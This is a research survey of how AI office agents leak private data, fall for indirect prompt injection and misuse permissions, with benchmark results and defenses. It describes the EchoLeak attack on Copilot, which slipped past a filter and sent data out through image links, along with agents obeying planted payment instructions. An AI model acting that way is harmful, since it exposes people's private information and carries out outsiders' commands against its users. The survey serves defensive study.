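Business applications record where information came from and who may see or edit it. An email lists its sender and recipients, a spreadsheet has a list of editors, and a personnel system may show a salary only to the employee and a few managers. When an agent reads that salary, the figure becomes text in its context window, alongside public chat messages and emails from strangers. The context may also name the sender or the permitted readers, but nothing forces the agent to consider them when it writes to another application. If the context is later compacted, the summary may keep the salary and omit the restriction.

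An agent that loses track of where information came from and who may see it might write private information where the wrong people can read it, or obey an instruction from someone who had no right to give it.

### Private information in the wrong place

Researchers often judge leaks by "contextual integrity", a theory Helen Nissenbaum published in 2004. In this theory, whether a disclosure is appropriate depends on what the information is, whom it is about, who sends it, who receives it and the terms on which it is shared. For example, an applicant's background check may belong in a recruiter's files but not in a routine update to the hiring manager.

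*AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents respect limits on who may see information, using 936 tasks across 11 applications, including Gmail, Slack, Salesforce and PayPal. Tasks involve 2.3 applications on average, and the agent can complete them without disclosing anything private. In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to send an update on a job candidate, using material from Gmail and Google Docs. It found a background check and disclosed it to the hiring manager.

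The table gives results for some of the 12 agents tested. A task counts as a leak if at least one protected item reaches someone who should not have it.

| Model and agent software | Tasks completed | Leaked in a single run | Leaked in at least one of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 97.1% | 32.5% | 46.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenClaw | 95.4% | 36.9% | 48.1% |
| Claude Opus 5, OpenClaw | 96.7% | 43.6% | 58.0% |
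| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI Agents SDK | 96.9% | 45.0% | 54.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google ADK | 95.4% | 79.3% | 96.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Google ADK | 99.0% | 94.4% | 98.2% |

All of these agents completed at least 95 percent of the tasks, so a high completion rate doesn't show that an agent will avoid leaking information. The software around the model also matters, since the share of tasks in which Opus 5 leaked information was 11 percentage points higher in OpenClaw than in Claude Code.

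These rates are much too high to apply to ordinary office work. Guo and colleagues first ran each task with GPT-5.6 Sol and kept only those in which it leaked private information. They also worded the requests to encourage oversharing, for instance by asking for a self-contained briefing, but never asked for the private information itself. The agents did not see the privacy rules used for grading, but an item counted as protected only if a language model objected to its disclosure in all three roles it was given, including that of a person who cares little about privacy.

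The repeated runs suggest that most leaks are consistent errors of judgment. Opus 5 in Claude Code leaked at least once in five runs on 46 percent of tasks. If every run on every task had carried an independent 32.5 percent risk of a leak, that figure would have been 86 percent. The lower figure indicates that it tended to leak on the same tasks each time.

Agents protected some kinds of data much better than others. On average, they leaked 84.7 percent of the protected personal preferences and 76.5 percent of the booking details, but only 29.4 percent of the US social security numbers and 17.1 percent of the credit-card details. They seem to recognize data that looks sensitive in any context, but often miss data that is sensitive only because of who will read it.

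A modest risk of leaking private information in each task adds up over a series of tasks. *PrivacyFlow* (Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2026) introduced PrivacyBench, which has 986 sequences of about six tasks each, involving mail, calendars, notes and social media. Every private fact has a list of people who may know it, but the agent has to infer this list from the situation. Gemini 3.8 Flash avoided leaks in 89.5 percent of tasks but in only 52.9 percent of whole sequences. Kimi K2 avoided them in 68.1 percent of tasks and 13.0 percent of sequences.

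Task failures tend to cluster, but these leaks are spread almost evenly. If each of six tasks carried an independent risk of a leak, Gemini would get through about 51 percent of sequences without one, which is close to the actual figure. Leaks were also not much more common later in a sequence, with Gemini leaking in 9.6 to 12.4 percent of tasks at every position from the first to the seventh. Forgetting over a long history therefore probably explains few of these leaks. More likely, the agent never considered the restriction when it chose what to write.

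Users may not notice the leaks, because 86 to 92 percent of them, depending on the model, happened in tasks that the agent otherwise completed successfully. A guardrail like those in AutomationBench would catch such a leak only if the task's author had foreseen it.

An agent can leave out a private fact and still reveal it. In a pilot test, an agent sent an agenda that mentioned deviations from a procedure and remedial actions. From this, the manager under review could work out that a confidential audit was taking place.

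An agent can also leak less by saying less. *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models from 2025 and earlier on 125 office scenarios, each with four pieces of information to pass on and four to withhold. DeepSeek-R1 leaked in the fewest scenarios, 15.8 percent, but passed on only 53 percent of the information the recipient needed. GPT-5 passed on 93 percent and leaked in 27.8 percent of scenarios.

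### Instructions from outsiders

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker places an instruction in something the agent will read, such as an email, a web page or a support ticket. The agent then follows it as if it came from the user. The attacker doesn't need access to the agent. A language model receives the user's request and the stranger's email as one sequence of text and has to distinguish instructions from data. The harm often occurs in another application, for instance when an instruction in an email leads the agent to make a payment.

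*EchoLeak* (2025) analyzes a documented attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read an employee's emails and files. The attacker only had to send the employee a specially written email. When the employee later asked Copilot about sensitive material, instructions in the email could make Copilot add an image to its answer and put the sensitive data in the image's web address. Loading the image would send the data to the attacker. Copilot had a filter for injected instructions and restrictions on outside links, but the attack got past them.

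According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Microsoft has fixed it and reported no known attacks on customers. In a similar case called ShadowLeak, an email could make ChatGPT's research agent search a Gmail inbox for private data and send it to an outside website. Because the request that sent the data came from the provider's servers, the user's company might find no trace of it on its own computers.

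Measured success rates for such attacks depend heavily on the agent's software and the number of attempts. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6. When the model used a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded in 78.6 percent of cases. With safeguards, the 200-attempt figure fell to 57.1 percent. In a restricted programming environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded.

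The rates were much lower by July. The Decoder reported that no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts in 2.0 percent of cases against Opus 5 and 5.5 percent against Opus 4.8. In September, Anthropic described Claude Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model so far on an external test of indirect prompt injection.

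An attack success rate of zero covers only the attacks in the test. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a commissioned test of Claude Code in which no attack succeeded. It reports that a researcher then succeeded in about 60 to 80 percent of a small number of targeted attempts.

Cheaper models are often much easier to mislead. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) reports a test of 27 models with sandboxed tools. On average, the 12 low-cost models attempted an unauthorized action in 60 percent of trials, compared with 19 percent for the 15 leading models. A company that uses a cheap model for routine email may therefore take on more risk than the results for the best models suggest.

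### Acting for someone who lacks permission

An agent may have broader access than the person who gives it a task. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives the example of an employee who asks for everyone's salaries. The employee isn't allowed to open the personnel database, but the agent is, because it also does administrative work. If the agent answers by using its own permissions instead of the employee's, it becomes a "confused deputy", a program that uses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. This happens even though the request contains no hidden instruction and the employee's identity is genuine.

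Prompt injection can lead to the same problem. In an example from *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a user asks an agent to summarize the invoices in a mailbox, and one message contains a payment request. The agent passes the request to a finance agent without mentioning that it had permission only to read. The payment service then receives valid credentials and pays. It can verify which program is calling, but it can't detect that the request came from a stranger's email.

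Mellafe Zuvic examined three common developer toolkits, LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, and found that all three can limit which tools an agent may use, but none automatically checks whether the values in a particular call are permitted. Unless the developer adds such a check, an agent with permission to issue refunds could send one to an attacker's account.

### When is a found instruction legitimate?

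Office work depends on written rules, so agents can't avoid prompt injection by ignoring every instruction they find. AutomationBench's tasks require agents to follow policies in inboxes and spreadsheets, even when a policy overrides what would otherwise seem reasonable. Shepard and Salimans recognized that following these policies looks much like falling for prompt injection, so they named the policy documents in the requests to avoid rewarding agents for obeying any text they came across. In the scheduling task, for example, the user tells the agent to check the meeting priority policy in the spreadsheet.

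Naming the document gives it some of the user's authority. But this works only for rules the user knows about, and it offers little protection if outsiders can edit the document. Naming the document also makes the test easier than many real requests, in which an employee expects a colleague to know the rules already.

In the scheduling task, whether the agent should follow an instruction depends on who sent it. Shepard and Salimans list the inbox as a place to check for emails that override the policy, but the agent should ignore the email from the outside partner. If the chief executive had sent the same words, the agent should probably have followed them. The agent therefore has to keep track of who sent each message.

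The application's record of who wrote or edited a text is better evidence of its source than anything stated in the text. The record can still be wrong, because an attacker may have taken over a colleague's account.

It also helps to ask whether the instruction goes beyond the task. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) argues that an agent may infer useful steps but should not assume authority it wasn't given. By this standard, a policy may determine which meeting the agent renames, but it can't authorize the agent to send the customer list to a new address.

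The limit is harder to apply when a rule determines who receives information. In the Meridian task, an attacker could forge the routing policy to redirect confidential news, and the agent would still seem to be following the request. In the tests Mellafe Zuvic reports, GLM-4.7 attempted the unauthorized action in 28 percent of trials when the injected request was crude, and in every trial when the action seemed necessary for the user's task.

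Before an action with serious consequences, the agent can ask the user to confirm. The survey recommends that the question describe the actual effect, such as the recipients and attachment of an email. A user who is asked only whether to continue cannot tell that the recipient is wrong.

### Defenses that preserve origin and permission

The simplest defense is to give the agent less access. Mellafe Zuvic's ScopeGate checks every tool call before it takes effect. The tool must be on an approved list, restricted values such as account numbers must be on their own approved lists, payments must stay under a limit, and calls that need an idempotency key must have one. ScopeGate blocks any call that fails a check, and it makes this decision without a language model.

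ScopeGate blocked all 48 prepared attempts to bypass it, as well as 29 unauthorized calls from a model that could see why earlier ones had failed. It allowed all 10 legitimate calls, but with so small a sample, the true rate at which it wrongly blocks legitimate calls could be as high as about 26 percent. The test also did not measure how many whole tasks an agent completes under these restrictions.

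The approved lists must come from the company, not the model, because an injected instruction could otherwise change both the rules and the action. This conflicts with how AutomationBench stores its policies. The Meridian routing rule, for example, is in the inbox, so an employee would have to find it and enter it in the configuration before ScopeGate could enforce it.

*DelegateGuard* (2026) limits agents that pass work to one another by controlling which destinations an agent may reach, whether it may pass on its permissions, and whether those permissions end when the user withdraws them. The paper reports that agents in three arrangements were as useful with these limits as without them. Such limits could prevent the mailbox agent from turning permission to read invoices into permission to pay them.

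But limits on access don't prevent leaks that use only permitted actions. In the hiring example, the agent may have had good reason both to open the candidate's file and to write to the manager. Its mistake was to include a particular piece of information from the file in the message.

CaMeL, a 2025 system, separates trusted instructions from untrusted data. It writes its plan as a program in restricted Python, so that text the agent reads later can't change the sequence of actions. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) explains that CaMeL also checks where data came from at each tool call. It can therefore block an email with confidential contents even if the agent has permission to send emails. FIDES, also from 2025, labels data by how confidential and how trustworthy it is.

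A fixed plan works less well when the agent must read a policy to find out what to do. In the Meridian task, a strict rule against taking recipients from emails would block the correct notice as well as a forged one, unless someone had marked the policy as trusted. These systems also need correct labels, but colleagues often understand who may see a fact without anyone writing it down.

PrivacyFlow tries to infer who may see each piece of information. Before acting, it notes where the information came from, whom it concerns and why it was collected. It then estimates what each recipient could work out from it, and removes details, makes them less specific or asks the user. A separate agent carries out the approved plan, although nothing technically prevents that agent from sharing more than the plan allows.

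Staab and colleagues compared six models on PrivacyBench with and without this method. The task score runs from 0 to 1.

| Model | Sequences without a leak | Average task score | Sequences with a full score and no leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 52.9% → 75.1% | 0.970 → 0.942 | 46.1% → 54.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.8% → 68.8% | 0.964 → 0.909 | 32.9% → 42.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 51.6% → 81.7% | 0.846 → 0.759 | 21.1% → 21.5% |
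| GPT-5.4 | 38.3% → 75.3% | 0.922 → 0.766 | 26.8% → 19.2% |
| Kimi K2 | 13.0% → 58.8% | 0.892 → 0.780 | 7.7% → 15.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 14.6% → 69.8% | 0.902 → 0.716 | 9.5% → 12.4% |

The method prevented many leaks for every model, but it helped less when the work also had to be complete (last column). By that measure, Gemini 3.1 Pro gained about nine points, Sonnet 4.6 hardly changed, and GPT-5.4 did worse than without it. With the method, Gemini 3.8 Flash also took 3.9 times as long and used 2.9 times as many tokens.

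Much of the lost work may be avoidable. Gemini 3.8 Flash failed 240 tasks with PrivacyFlow that it had completed without PrivacyFlow. In 201 of these, the model leaked nothing in either run, so the failure did not come from fixing a leak. Usually the plan had left out details that the task required.

A simple instruction to protect privacy was no substitute for PrivacyFlow. In tests with three models, it changed the share of tasks without a leak by at most 3.2 percentage points, and Gemini 3.8 Flash leaked slightly more often with the instruction. It lowered Sonnet 4.6's task score as much as PrivacyFlow did, without improving privacy.

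Agents can recover some of the blocked work by asking the user. If disclosures the user approved count as acceptable, the share of GPT-5.4's sequences with no leak and an average score of at least 0.5 rises from 69.9 to 98.2 percent. But the agent consulted the user in 89 percent of tasks, which leaves little of the work automated. Another language model played the user and accepted most proposals, including some disclosures that real employees might have refused.

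## What reduces these failures, and by how much?

The largest measured gains come from newer models, from training on similar tasks and from telling an agent where to look. Researchers also recommend some remedies, such as rereading every record after changing it, for which no one has published how much they help with office work. Idempotency keys prevent duplicates and limits on where data may go prevent leaks, but neither helps much when an agent never finds the right record.

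### Better tools or better directions

Shepard and Salimans tested three sets of tools on AutomationBench in April 2026. The standard set lets the agent search for and call raw APIs. The second set replaces these with simplified actions from Zapier's product, and the third offers only the actions that the task needs. The table also includes their test with hints that named the functions to call but not the values to enter.

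| What the agent received | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw APIs | 9.6% | 1.5% |
| Simplified actions | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| Only the actions the task needs | 14.3% | 3.8% |
| Hints naming the functions | – | about 80–100% |

The best set of tools raised Gemini's score by half, but Gemini still failed six out of seven tasks. Haiku's gain from simplified actions was within the usual variation between runs.

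Haiku needed more than the right tools. It completed 3.8 percent of the tasks when only the necessary actions were available, but most of them when it was given hints. In the scheduling task, the short list of actions would include one for reading email, but the agent would learn only from a hint that it should check the inbox for messages about the policy.

The hints leave out the values, so the agent still has to read the calendar event's ID, keep it and write it in the Slack message. Small models usually managed this, so on tasks this short, carrying values seems to be a smaller problem than knowing which values to get. But the hints also serve as a checklist, which makes the remaining work easier to track. The result may also not apply to SaaS-Bench runs of 200 steps or more.

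A company can't write such hints for every request, because the writer must first work out how to do the task. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) automated part of this work in *EnvOpt*. A coding agent running Claude Opus 4.8 studied how another agent handled practice tasks, then reorganized the applications' data and tools to make them easier to use. For AutomationBench, it wrote a cheat sheet of API functions for common actions, such as posting to Slack or recording a payment, and a program that shows the mailbox as plain text. The table shows the results on 200 other tasks, averaged over three runs.

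| Model | Original applications | New tools only | New tools and reorganized data | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.3% | 6.3% | 16.7% | −73% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.2% | 21.8% | 24.7% | −89% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 20.7% | – | 32.8% | −69% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28.5% | – | 33.3% | −77% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33.8% | 35.2% | 35.2% | −68% |

Opus 5, the strongest model, completed fewer than three more tasks in every 200, a gain that could be due to chance. For such a model, the main benefit is the lower cost. The preparation cost about $150 and saved about $0.80 per task with Opus 5, so it would pay for itself after fewer than 200 tasks.

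Mistakes in the preparation can affect every later task. In a data-engineering test, the coding agent wrote a program that split database commands at each semicolon, even inside quoted text. The flaw went unnoticed through four rounds of improvement, and the agents that used the program wasted effort working around it.

### Code, ready-made tools and screens

*Is Bash All You Need?* (Mak, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) compares agents doing the same office tasks with different tools. One version gives the agent typed tools, each of which performs one defined action, such as sending a message. Another gives it a shell, a command line where it can run any program. In another version, the agent writes programs that can use only the typed tools. The table shows the share of 174 tasks completed in TheAgentCompany, a simulated software firm with four shared services and 17 simulated colleagues.

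| Tools | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Typed tools | 24.1% | 25.3% |
| Programs limited to typed tools | 29.9% | 24.1% |
| Shell | 50.6% | 47.7% |
| Shell and typed tools | 50.0% | 47.7% |

The shell doubled Opus 4.8's completion rate and reduced the cost per task from $1.20 to $0.37. One possible reason is that a program can copy a value from one service to another without the model repeating it. The restricted programs can do this too, but they helped little or not at all. About a third of the calls to run them failed, which may have hidden some of the benefit. The shell's advantage may also reflect the models' training, which includes a lot of command-line work, or gaps in the 60 typed tools, which the researchers wrote themselves.

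The shell raised the completion rate by only five or six percentage points on 480 tasks in banking, consulting and law. It can also run harmful commands, so Mak and colleagues recommend it only where a company can isolate it from other systems.

The evidence on whether agents do better with a screen or a command line is mixed. *GUI vs. CLI* compares agents on 440 desktop tasks in 18 applications, with the same starting records and graders. The best agent using a screen completed 59.1 percent of the tasks, and the best using a command line completed 48.2 percent. After the researchers used the graders to help improve its instructions, the command-line agent completed 69.3 percent. Some of that gain may not carry over to other tasks, because the graders define what counts as success in this test.

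In *OpenComputer* (2026), agents using screens also succeeded more often on 343 shared tasks. GPT-5.4 completed 75.2 percent, averaging 288 seconds per task, while Claude Code, a command-line agent, completed fewer but averaged 141 seconds.

Websites can also provide their own tools for agents to use. The company nekuda tested such tools in its own *WindTunnel benchmark run* (2026), which had 49 tasks on eight sites. Agents with these tools succeeded in 97 percent of attempts. Agents that read screenshots or the page's structure succeeded in 84 to 94 percent and cost 3 to 11 times as much.

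*Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* cites evidence that the gap between using screens and using APIs has narrowed with successive Claude models. For the strongest models, the choice between them may therefore affect speed and cost more than success. Tool design seems to matter at least as much as whether the agent clicks or sends commands.

### Memory outside the context window

An agent that keeps a task list in a file can reread it after compaction, but the list may be wrong. In SaaS-Bench's reimbursement task, for example, Claude Opus 4.6 checked off the misdated bill.

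A safer list would draw on the applications' replies. Each time an application confirmed a change, the agent's software would store the record's identifier and new value, and the model could not by itself mark a step as done. Such a list would have shown a bill dated 19 March and no later correction. SagaLLM keeps similar records but was tested on planning problems. No published test appears to show how much such records help in office work across applications.

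Even an accurate record can prevent only some failures. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) compares lists that the agent writes with records that software maintains. One of its tests, PM-Bench, requires an agent to carry out planned actions at the right times during a simulated week. A record can keep the agent from acting on a cancelled plan, but most failures on PM-Bench have other causes, such as the agent not noticing when it is time to act. Similarly, a perfect list of completed changes would not show that an agent had never looked for the routing policy.

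Procedural memory stores lessons about how to do a type of task, such as which policy to check before a refund. In May 2026, Microsoft released STATE-Bench to measure whether this memory helps. It has 450 tasks in travel, customer support and shopping, and the agent attempts each task five times. A program checks changes to the records, while a language model judges tasks that depend on following a procedure or giving information. Without memory, GPT-5.1 completed fewer than half of the tasks reliably, and it succeeded in all five runs on about 30 percent of travel tasks.

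A few weeks later, Microsoft (2026) added procedural memory to its agent service. The service examines logs of earlier runs and extracts instructions on when a procedure applies, which steps to take and which checks to make. When a similar task arrives, it adds the relevant procedure to the agent's context. Microsoft, which sells the service, reports "about a 5% improvement" on STATE-Bench and Tau-Bench, but doesn't say whether this means percentage points or a relative gain. A score of 30 percent could therefore have risen to 35 percent or only to 31.5.

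*Daedalus* (Edy, Conti and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence for work across applications. It compares eight methods of building procedural memory on 70 operations tasks from AutomationBench. GPT-5.6 Luna attempted every task five times with each method. The table shows five of the methods; the other three averaged between 33 and 36 percent.

| Memory | Average success | Success in all five runs |
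|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7% | 12.9% |
| ExpeL | 42.6% | 21.4% |
| Daedalus, with the benchmark's training tasks | 40.0% | 24.3% |
| Daedalus, with tasks it generated itself | 36.0% | 21.4% |
| ACE | 26.3% | 10.0% |
| ReasoningBank | 19.1% | 2.9% |

ExpeL, which learns by comparing successful and failed attempts, gained almost 11 points. Without training tasks, Daedalus gained only about four points, a difference that could be due to chance. Two of the methods made performance worse, so a company should test a memory system on its own work before relying on it.

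Lessons seem to help agents more when each one is tested first. Daedalus keeps a lesson only if an agent that failed a practice task then succeeds three times in a row with the lesson in its context. On AppWorld, the lessons it kept raised GPT-5.4-mini's success rate from 44.3 to 60.2 percent. With lessons drawn from exploring the applications without practice tasks, the rate was 35.7 percent. Building the set of tested lessons cost about $110, and using it added nothing to the cost of a run.

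Adding or revising lessons can make agents less successful. When Edy and colleagues continued practice beyond 90 sessions, success fell, partly because the software merged similar lessons and misstated when some applied. In *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents*, Belikova, Parchiev and colleagues (2026) found that one round of revision raised scores by 3.7 to 6.7 points across 382 workplace tasks, but some skills became so specific to one professional role that they worked less well in others.

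Procedural memory probably helps an agent more with finding information than with carrying it between applications, because it can record that a company keeps its routing policy in the inbox but can't supply the ID of today's meeting.

### Checking the records

Shi and colleagues recommend that agents do a read-back before marking a step as complete, but they did not test this. Read-backs would probably add few steps. The reimbursement task involves about eight new or changed records, so even three extra steps for each would add only about 24 steps to a run of 210.

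A read-back catches an error only if the agent compares the right field with the request. In the Arcturus Digital task, Opus 4.6 looked at the customer balance, which was correct, but the error was in the customer type. Finding an error is also not enough, since the leading models that Hu and colleagues tested usually failed to recover even when told where their mistake was.

Using a separate checker, usually another language model, avoids relying on the agent's own judgment. The checker needs access to more than the agent's last message, because with only that message it might have accepted the false confirmation in Microsoft's hotel example.

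Edy and colleagues measured how well such a checker works on one run of each of the 70 operations tasks. The checker received the request, a list of conditions for success and the log of the run, but not the official verdict. It accepted 80.7 percent of the successful runs, and 86.3 percent of the runs it accepted had succeeded. Their figures for overall agreement imply that about 40 percent of all runs succeeded. Using only the accepted runs would raise the share of correct results from about 40 to 86 percent, but would discard about a fifth of the successful runs.

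The same checker would be less useful for a weaker agent. If an agent succeeded in only 10 percent of runs and the checker's error rates stayed the same, about half of the runs it accepted would be wrong. For an agent that succeeded in 56 percent of runs, about 8 percent of the accepted runs would be wrong.

These figures are probably too optimistic for ordinary work, because the list of conditions came from the benchmark's own requirements. A checker in a company would have to work out the conditions from the request and the records. If the routing policy is in an email that nobody mentioned, the checker could miss it just as the agent did.

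### Choosing among several runs

If an agent succeeds only some of the time, a checker can also choose among several attempts. On SaaS-Bench, keeping the best of three runs raised the average partial score by about eight points, but this assumes the checker always picks the best run.

Suppose an agent has a 40 percent chance of success in each of three independent runs. At least one run will succeed 78 percent of the time. If a company uses the first run that the checker from *Daedalus* accepts, it will get a correct result about 65 percent of the time and a wrong one about 10 percent of the time. In the remaining 25 percent, the checker will reject all three runs and a person will have to do the task. The real gain would be smaller, because an agent tends to fail repeatedly on the same tasks.

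A company can't simply discard a failed attempt in a live application, but it could have several runs read the records and propose changes, then carry out only the proposal the checker selects. This approach appears to be untested on multi-application benchmarks.

### Fixed workflows

In a fixed workflow, an ordinary program determines the order of the steps, moves the data, and calls a model only for decisions that need judgment. For the scheduling conflict, the program would fetch both meetings and the priority policy, and the model would decide which meeting takes priority. The program would then rename the other meeting and put both IDs in the Slack message. The model could not lose the calendar event's ID because the program would keep track of it.

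Microsoft's free tool Conductor applies this idea to groups of agents. A developer writes the steps and conditions in a file, and the software determines the next step without calling a model. Microsoft gives no measurement of the tool's effect on errors.

AutomationBench provides the closest evidence on fixed workflows. Small models did well when given hints, and also on a separate set of simple tasks with explicit instructions, which suggests that models are fairly reliable once someone has specified the steps. A program should be at least as reliable at following fixed steps, but neither test measured a fixed workflow directly.

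The main limit of fixed workflows is that someone has to foresee what each task requires. A workflow for closing sales might check support cases for the customer but not for its parent company. It would then miss the escalation team in the Meridian sale, and in every other sale with the same structure. Fixed workflows therefore work best for frequent tasks that change little.

### Human approval

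An agent can ask a person to approve actions it can't undo. For the Meridian sale, the agent would need to ask only once, before sending the two emails, because it can reverse the change to the deal. The question should give the recipients, the amount, and the exchange rate with its date, so that the person can spot an outdated rate.

Human approval can't catch work that the agent has forgotten. If the agent never drafts the email to the escalation team, nobody will be asked to approve it. Frequent approval requests also take up much of the time the agent was supposed to save, and people may start to approve them without reading.

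STATE-Bench's user experience score depends partly on whether a language model judges that the agent presented options and asked for confirmation before acting. But Microsoft has not reported whether agents that ask more often make fewer wrong changes. There is better evidence on narrower problems, such as choosing between records with similar names. In those cases, agents that asked stopped acting on the wrong record but completed fewer tasks.

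### Training in simulated applications

Developers can also train a model on tasks in simulated applications, where mistakes harm nobody. In *AssetForge*, Liu, Tang and Chen (2026) used language models to create 6,000 business tasks with starting records, policies and automatic checks. They built these tasks from the simulated applications and types of check in AutomationBench. They then trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small open model, to imitate a stronger model's solutions.

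The table compares the model before and after training on two sets of examples, one from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and one from GLM-5.3.

| Test | Before training | Trained with DeepSeek's examples | Trained with GLM's examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench, 600 public tasks | 9.3% | 41.2% | 41.2% |
| AppWorld, normal tasks | 59.5% | 71.4% | 64.3% |
| AppWorld, harder tasks | 30.2% | 39.1% | 34.8% |

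Training raised the small model's score by about 32 points on AutomationBench but only 5 to 12 on AppWorld, whose applications it had not trained on. It then matched Claude Opus 4.8's published score of 41.0 percent on AutomationBench's public tasks. On AppWorld's harder tasks, it remained far behind a system using the older Claude Opus 4.7 with different agent software, which completed 85.6 percent. Two models with equal scores on AutomationBench can therefore differ greatly on other work.

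Liu and colleagues found no copies or close variants of the public tasks in their training data, so the model had apparently learned how these applications and this type of task work rather than memorizing the answers. That knowledge would be useful to a company with the same applications, but it makes the score a poor predictor of how the model would do with other applications or types of task.

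Training can carry over better than this. *Trace2World* (2026) describes simulated phone applications reconstructed from logs of real use. Training a small model in them raised its success rate by 21.6 points on the applications it trained on and by 13.6 points on new ones. The model also improved on tasks involving new combinations of applications. On 100 tasks on real phones, it kept 87.5 percent of the gain it had shown in simulation.

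### Better models or better software

Better software around the models is unlikely to explain much of the rise in AutomationBench scores between April and November, because Zapier gave the agents the same two tools and 50-step limit throughout.

Scores also differ widely between models tested on the same version of the benchmark, 1.0.6, so repairs to the benchmark can't explain the differences. Liu and colleagues found that GLM-5.2 completed 29.5 percent of the public tasks and GLM-5.3 completed 48.7 percent. The published scores are 41.0 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 50.3 percent for Claude Opus 5.

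Giving a weak model better software can improve results almost as much as switching to a newer model. Li and colleagues used an automatic method called Meta-Harness to improve the software around Claude Haiku 4.5, raising the model's score from 2.3 to about 7 percent. Adding their reorganized applications raised it to about 18 percent. Replacing Haiku 4.5 with Haiku 5.5, without either improvement, gave 20.7 percent. For Opus 5, the improved software alone brought no gain.

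Scores still depend on how researchers run a model. Li and colleagues measured 33.8 percent for Opus 5 on 200 of the public tasks, compared with the published 50.3 percent on all 600. The gap of more than 16 points is too large to be chance. The amount of reasoning allowed may explain it, but the two sources don't give enough detail to confirm this. Comparisons between models are therefore more reliable when one team has run both in the same way.

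Training on similar tasks may account for part of the rise since April. Zapier has published the simulated applications and describes the partial score as a useful signal for training. Although the test set is private, a developer can still give a model thousands of practice tasks in the same applications. *AssetForge* shows that such practice can add more than 30 points, but no public evidence shows whether Google, OpenAI or Anthropic did anything similar.

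Practice of this kind probably doesn't explain the whole rise, since models also improved on desktop tests with different applications. Researchers could test this directly by giving the best models of April and November the same new tasks in applications that neither had practiced with. If the gap were much smaller there than on AutomationBench, familiarity with the benchmark would be a likely reason.
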